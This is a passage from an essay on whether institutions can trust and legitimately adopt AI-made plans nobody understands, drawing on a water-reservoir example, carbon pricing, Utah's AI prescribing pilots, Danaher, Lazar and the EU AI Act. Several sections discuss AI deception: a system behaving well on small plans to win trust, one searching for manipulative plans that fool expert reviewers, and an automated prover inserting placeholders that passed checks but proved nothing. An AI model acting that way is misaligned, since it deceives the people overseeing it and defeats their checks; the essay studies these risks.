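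The water committee has the same difficulty if the system's last forty plans all worked. Even if the new plan is just like the old ones, forty successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 7 per cent. If the new plan is different, for example because it releases an engineered microbe into the river, the committee may learn almost nothing from the record. A deceptive system would also behave well on small plans first to get people to trust it with something important, so a good record can't rule out deception.

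A plan that allows only one attempt is the hardest case, because it cannot be tested first on a small group, such as 100 patients. Liability does not help much either, since no insurer can restore a valley's river. The Utah office says it becomes less willing to test a use of AI as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo. That is prudent, but it means institutions are least able to build trust in stages for the most important decisions.

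Institutions can sometimes make trial attempts before carrying out a plan in full. Two months before the first Moon landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. The committee could similarly try the microbe in a sealed tank. A tank has no floods or migrating birds, though, and someone has to judge whether those differences matter. Understanding why a plan works is most valuable here, because a person who understands it can say which differences would change the result.

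### Carbon pricing

Economists have understood for about a century why it helps to charge polluters for the harm they do. If a government taxes carbon dioxide at £50 a tonne, a factory that can cut its emissions for £20 a tonne will cut them, and one that would have to spend £80 will pay the tax. The cuts happen where they are cheapest, and no official has to know where that is. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including over two dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement supporting a carbon tax, but the United States still has no national carbon price.

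Sometimes a single participant can veto a plan. The European Commission proposed a carbon tax in 1992, but European tax laws needed the consent of every member state, and some refused. The European Union later created a market in emission permits, which opened in 2005. The economic reasoning had hardly changed, since the market also puts a price on carbon, but it needed only a qualified majority, so no single government could block it.

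People who would lose from a plan can also stop it, even if others would gain more. In 2018 the French government cancelled an increase in fuel taxes after weeks of protests, many by people who depended on their cars. Compensation doesn't always solve this. Canada returned most of the money from its fuel charge to households, and most got back more than they had directly paid, but the government still dropped the consumer charge in 2025.

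Ignorance was probably only part of the reason those voters didn't support the plan. In 2022, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that people in Canada and Switzerland underestimated their rebates, but that telling them the true amounts did little to increase their support.

Countries also have a reason to wait for one another. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs £50 and prevents £150 of harm, spread evenly over 100 countries. A country that acts alone pays £50 and gains £1.50. If all 100 countries cut a tonne, each pays £50 and gains £150. Every government could understand that they would all gain by acting together and still do nothing.

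Institutions sometimes adopt plans despite these obstacles. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that carbon prices covered about 28 per cent of the world's emissions, although many of the prices were low.

### Inadequate equilibria

Yudkowsky gives a more general account in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and he calls one inadequate if it leaves large, achievable benefits unclaimed. He gives three main reasons for this. The people who could fix a problem may gain nothing by fixing it. Decision-makers may be unable to tell which of their advisers is right. The system may also be broken in several places at once, so that no one can improve it unless many others change too. Carbon pricing has all three problems, since politicians lose votes now for benefits that arrive decades later, voters hear conflicting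 claims, and countries wait for one another to act.

One of his examples is intravenous food for babies whose intestines do not work. The standard American product used soybean oil and could damage the liver. Some doctors had reported for years that a fish-oil product was safer, but American regulators did not approve it until 2018. The doctors understood the problem but could not change what regulators approved and hospitals bought.

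The theory is easy to misuse, because anyone whose plan has been rejected can blame bad incentives, even though the people who rejected it may have known something the planner did not. If the committee turned down the reservoir plan because a farmer had noticed the problem with the wells, an outsider might mistake this for an inadequate equilibrium. Yudkowsky recommends making bets and running small experiments to find out how often such judgements are right.

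A far more capable planner could treat winning approval as part of the task. The reservoir plan pays farmers to stop growing maize but offers nothing to the owner of the mill that buys it, who might persuade the council to refuse permission for the compressors. A better plan would offer him something too. The planner could also use the same skill to win votes by hiding a plan's costs, and the persuasion experiments suggest that voters might not notice.

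### Institutional limits and competitive pressure

If institutions are this hard to move, they may limit how quickly AI can change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and from the spread of those products. Organisations then have to adapt the way they work, which can take decades. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them.

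Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, partly agrees. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists laws, habits and the slow pace of experiments among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. But he expects intelligence to get around many of them over time, and he thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push institutions the other way. Once AI makes better and faster decisions than people about investments or suppliers, a company that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that does not. Governments and cultural institutions face similar pressures. No one has to decide that people should give up control, because those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Companies will also invest less in training people for work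 they expect to automate, which would leave fewer people able to review the AI's decisions.

*AI as Normal Technology* has some support from medicine. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that since 2016 the Mayo Clinic has hired 55 per cent more radiologists, and that it now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. One hospital is not much evidence about the whole economy. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change, so slow adoption alone doesn't show which of the two views is right.

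Utah provides evidence for both. Although the task was simple, Doctronic's system was still in its first phase after seven months, with a physician approving every renewal. The state also removed two drugs from its list. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this for a field where mistakes hurt people and the law requires a licence.

Yet the state agreed to the pilot without asking its own medical board, and in October it approved three more. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly because its programme was the most mature, and that they had also talked to regulators in Arizona. This gives states that want such companies a reason to compete for them.

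Price adds to the pressure. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), and a clinic that pays a doctor to see every patient would struggle to match that. When reviewers called 31 per cent of the cases that Doctronic's system had passed to physicians "overly cautious", one of the founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may benefit patients, who would get their medicine sooner. The Utah office says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by passing fewer cases to people, but a company that employs the physicians presumably saves money each time it doesn't need one.

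People have moved faster where the law requires no licence. Programmers already use code they have not read, and mathematicians certified the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone could explain it. Only the programmers' behaviour is much evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the mathematicians had a very reliable check that was easy to run and no competitor forcing them to hurry.

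So far, institutions have slowed the use of AI where a law makes someone answerable for each decision. The evidence from 2026 can't show whether such laws will last once systems have long records of success and human review is the main remaining cost. The Nolla pilot runs until October 2027, and the state will then have to decide whether to keep a more cautious process that makes treatment slower and more expensive. The water authority can spend a summer on a trial because it is under less pressure than a clinic, as its customers can't easily go elsewhere. But if a neighbouring authority adopts a similar plan without reading it and has clean water by June, the committee may find it hard to explain why its members haven't finished reading their own.

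## Whether people may be governed by plans they cannot understand

Suppose the reservoir plan works, but only because the authority used its legal powers to make the last few farms accept payment and stop growing maize. One of the farmers asks why his valley had to give up the crop when the two beside it did not. The committee can show him that the water is clean, but none of its members can answer his question. The plan was good in that it achieved what the committee wanted, but this does not show that it was legitimate, meaning that the authority had the right to impose it on him. Similarly, a neighbour who broke into his yard to mend a fence might do an excellent job without having any right to be there.

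### Better decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Officials may still hold power and sign every order, but neither they nor the public can follow the reasons for it.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. Judging legitimacy by procedure alone would rule out criticizing a respectful process that predictably led to disaster.

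Danaher's argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund. If good results make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at finding good results, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this because he thinks people are entitled to a justification they can comprehend. Danaher argues that favouring algorithms for their better results creates the same problem, probably in a worse form.

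Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses that store each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this wastes less room than keeping all the books together, but they can't find anything without directions from the computer. He fears that people could come to depend on computers in the same way for public decisions, through a series of changes that each look like an improvement. He says taxpayers should be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just be told what the program does.

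Even so, he doesn't recommend giving up algorithms. They could help understaffed agencies collect more tax, and careful design might remove some human prejudice, though programmers can also build in their own. He considers having human experts review the algorithms, but thinks this would leave ordinary citizens dependent on the experts. Expert review wouldn't be possible if the experts couldn't understand the plan either.

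### A democratic duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the people a decision affects. Under what he calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether officials have the authority to use their power and are using it within its proper limits.

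In one of Lazar's examples, a town appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and says he is a constable. He is telling the truth, but neither of you can show it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger authority over you, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

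Under this duty, officials must tell citizens which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and who was responsible, but they need not explain how a neural network works. Lazar illustrates this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that relied on averaged income to demand that thousands of people repay benefits. Anyone can see the flaw in averaging without reading the code. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight throughout, and so to have claimed benefits dishonestly while out of work.

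The reservoir plan could pass much of this test. The authority could publish the law that grants its powers, the goals it set, the measurements it supplied and the names of the members who voted, but it could not give the farmer the reasons for choosing his valley. Lazar thinks those reasons matter too, because a community that acts for reasons it can't examine is less self-governing. He compares such a community to a person who follows a horoscope and happens to do well.

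One objection is that most patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, and that patients usually share their doctors' aims and have reason to trust them. Governments often use algorithms where none of this holds. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in prison because a program predicts another crime, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed it.

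By this reasoning, the reservoir plan is an easier case than a bail decision, because people can measure algae and the committee wants clean water as much as its customers do. But the farmer's interests differ from theirs, so he has less reason to accept the result as proof that he was treated fairly.

### Expert decisions people already accept

Few people could calculate how much chlorine their tap water needs or check the forecasts behind an interest rate, yet they live under such decisions. Many would say the decisions are legitimate because people can challenge them and remove the officials responsible. Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* discusses the view that nobody can issue binding directives without the standing to hold people accountable for following them. If this view is right, knowing more than others does not by itself give an expert authority over them.

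Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts but regards this as a compromise that should be improved on if possible. He also thinks algorithms could widen the gap between citizens and those who govern them.

A right of appeal protects people less if no expert understands the plan. A resident who distrusts the chlorine dose can hire a chemist, who can recalculate it and testify in court. The farmer could hire a hydrologist, but the hydrologist might be unable to say whether the choice of valley was a mistake. He could still appeal, but he would have little evidence to offer. Removing officials works better, because voters need only notice that something has gone wrong. But they must notice in time, and a new committee may depend on the same system. Contestability and elections are therefore enough for plans with visible and reversible effects, but they offer much less protection against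 slow or permanent harm.

Lazar's requirement may also be too strict. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, imagines a talented student who drops out of a prejudiced college. The dean, the tutors and even the student conclude that he lacked ability. Brinkmann argues that injustice can make power illegitimate, so if people can't always detect injustice, they can't always tell whether their government is legitimate. Almost every government would then fail the publicity requirement, read literally. Lazar has a reasonable reply, since he allows that legitimacy comes in degrees. A government that helps people discover more of its mistakes is more legitimate, even if some injustices stay hidden.

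Comprehension may also affect whether people obey. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests that people's ability to evaluate the reasons for decisions helps maintain public trust. A plan that needs 60 farms to cooperate might therefore fail if the farmers see no reason for it.

### What European law requires

European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. She asked the firm that ran the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling in her case, C-203/22. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not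 enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which would answer the kind of "what if" question that Grimm associates with understanding why. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. Overseers should understand what the system can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

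These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the part of the Act containing Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as education, employment and policing. For safety components covered by other EU product laws, the date is 2 August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards are ready.

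Article 86 was not postponed, so it still appears to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them have been postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

A company could meet some of these duties without understanding its system. It could run the credit assessment again with a higher income and tell the customer how the result changed. This becomes harder when several facts matter together. With 100 facts about each customer, the company could vary 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so it would have to choose which results to report.

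These laws would probably help the farmer less. The court's ruling concerns decisions based on personal data, but the choice of valley may depend on soil and water. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, including safety components in the water supply, and a system that only advises a committee may not count as high-risk.

An explanation would have limited value even if the authority volunteered one. The authority could ask the system what would happen if his valley kept its maize, and pass on the answer that the algae would return. He would then know what the decision depended on, but would have no evidence for the prediction beyond the system's own output. Similarly, the overseers whom Article 14 requires could have a working stop switch but no way to judge when to use it.

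### Refusing any plan that nobody can explain

A simpler safeguard would be to refuse every plan that no one can explain. In an online exchange in 2015, an AI researcher suggested that a system should consult people about any plan that might force something on them, and drop the plan if anyone objected. He expected people to invoke a precautionary principle and decline a plan if even the most expert humans could not understand its significance.

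Giving everyone a veto would block almost every plan. In a region of ten million people, even if each had a one in a million chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about one in 22,000. Refusing only plans that experts can't understand is more practical. It would ensure that some person could examine the reasons for every plan that binds others, and it would block many plans whose permanent effects nobody could foresee. It would also reward developers for building systems that explain themselves well.

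But if the committee refuses a sound plan, swimmers and livestock remain exposed to toxic algae. The same rule in medicine would have denied patients general anaesthesia for more than a century. It also treats an acne cream and an engineered microbe alike, although doctors can stop prescribing the cream while nobody can recall the microbe. A better rule would require an explanation where mistakes are permanent and allow careful trials elsewhere.

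The rule also protects people only from their own plans. If an authority upstream released a microbe that no one understood, the microbe would flow into the reservoir whatever the committee had decided. Companies and armies that kept to the rule could lose to rivals that did not. The online essay *What Success Might Look Like* imagines an international institution that would stop people from trying to gain power by neglecting to understand their AI systems. Such an institution would solve much of the problem, but the essay assumes that countries have agreed to create it.

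The most serious weakness is that explanations may mislead. Another participant in the 2015 exchange warned that a system told to find plans people will say they understand might find manipulative ones. Suppose expert reviewers wrongly approve only 2 per cent of bad plans. If a system can predict their reactions and search through 500 bad plans, the chance that at least one would pass is over 99.99 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰).

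The researcher replied that a well-designed system would recognise this as deception and avoid it, because many overlapping constraints would shape its motives. Its developers would also watch for deviations as it grew more capable. That may be achievable, but people's safety would then come mainly from the system's honesty, since the rule works best with a system that has no motive to evade it.

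### Goals for people, means for machines

*What Success Might Look Like* proposes that people control what AI systems are for without understanding everything the systems do. Its main character, Alice, runs a company whose research she can't understand. Her AI assistant, Bob, explains how the work will affect things she recognises and which decisions she has to make. People also set the laws and values that all powerful systems must follow, and can change them later.

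The water committee could set goals and limits in the same way. It might ask for three summers without toxic algae, and specify that no farm may lose more than 5 per cent of its income and no well may fall by more than half a metre. The system could use any means within those limits. The farmer could argue that 5 per cent is too much without knowing any hydrology, and his neighbours could measure their own wells to check that the limit was being kept.

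The limits would protect only what someone had thought to list. Choosing the means can also involve choosing between people. Two plans might both meet every limit, but one might place most of the burden on a poorer valley. If the committee had not said how to share burdens, the system would in effect make that political decision. The committee could ask to see such choices before approving a plan, but it would have to recognise which ones were political.

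### An adviser for each side

People could also have other AI systems question the plan. In Alice's world, AIs built by another company examine Bob's work and intentions. The essay accepts that a human official would not catch a superintelligent system that intended to deceive him, so it relies on other AIs to do so. For the reservoir, the farmers, the mill owner and the residents downstream could each have their own adviser, as opponents in court have their own lawyers. The residents' adviser would have a particular reason to ask about wells.

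The benefit depends on how independent the advisers are. If each has a 30 per cent chance of missing the problem with the wells and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent. If they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same problems, it could still be 30 per cent.

Danaher considers giving every citizen an AI assistant and doubts that it would restore real participation. Wealthy organisations would have better data, and most people would depend on others to build their assistants. He points out that the best teams of humans and chess computers at the time did not include the strongest human players, who were too inclined to overrule the machine. Citizens might likewise get the best results by deferring to their advisers, and so understand no more than before. Still, a farmer with a capable adviser on his side can contest a plan better than one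 without, even if he must take much of the advice on trust.

### Stating what one does not understand

Institutions could also require decision-makers to admit what they don't understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone responsible for deploying an advanced AI system write a Personal Understanding Statement. The statement covers the system and its surroundings, the argument that the system is safe, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The person should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and say how it might need revising.

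The statement separates what its author understands directly from what he or she takes on trust, and has to justify that trust. It also lists what the author does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A committee member's list might begin like this:

| Part of the plan | Does she understand it? | Does her decision depend on it? | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the compressor motors are built | Hardly at all | No | Record the gap and continue |
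| How lower water affects the wells | Partly | Yes | Investigate further before voting |
| Why only one valley must give up maize | No | Yes | Get an explanation, justify relying on someone who understands it, or decline to decide |

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots and wants to use an AI agent to write the robots' software. Four people worked on it for 12 weeks. They found so many problems with the original case for using the agent that they instead considered whether the company should invest in better controls and more evidence. Preparing the statements also made them admit gaps in their understanding of a safety argument they had helped to write.

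Nobody has yet taken the proposed tests of understanding, such as defending the safety argument without help from AI. So there is no evidence that the tests can distinguish people who understand a system from people who have prepared good answers. The method also leaves open how long a chain of trust can be. A chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Hardwig says such a chain must end with someone who has the evidence, but if the engineers rely on the system, this one does not.

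A published statement would at least tell the farmer that the committee didn't know why the plan required his valley to stop growing maize, and what it had relied on instead. He could then challenge that decision, perhaps by showing that the system's earlier successes were all in lakes with no farms around them. Voters could also judge whether the members had been reasonable to proceed.

### Keeping people who can inspect the reasoning

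All these arrangements need people who can notice a missing goal, choose between advisers or tell when a statement of understanding is a bluff. *Automation Without Understanding* warns that the United States is losing such people in mathematics. Harvard has cut its overall doctoral intake by more than half, and George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year. The essay argues that a country can't quickly replace this expertise, because mathematicians learn to judge arguments by practising for years alongside people who already can. It compares mathematicians to the engineers at an automated water treatment plant who understand the chemistry and are needed when the automation fails.

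The essay argues for more funding, and smaller doctoral programmes do not prove that too few experts will remain. But it gives a good example of why checking by machine still requires experts. It proposes that AI systems should state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check. One team had an automated system try this with a geometry result found by AI. The system filled gaps in the proof with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing, and it took someone with enough mathematical knowledge to notice.

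The water authority could lose its own experts in the same way. If the system's plans keep working, the authority may see little reason to replace a hydrologist who retires. Ten years later, a farmer could report that his well had run dry, and the committee would have to ask the system whether its own plan was the cause.
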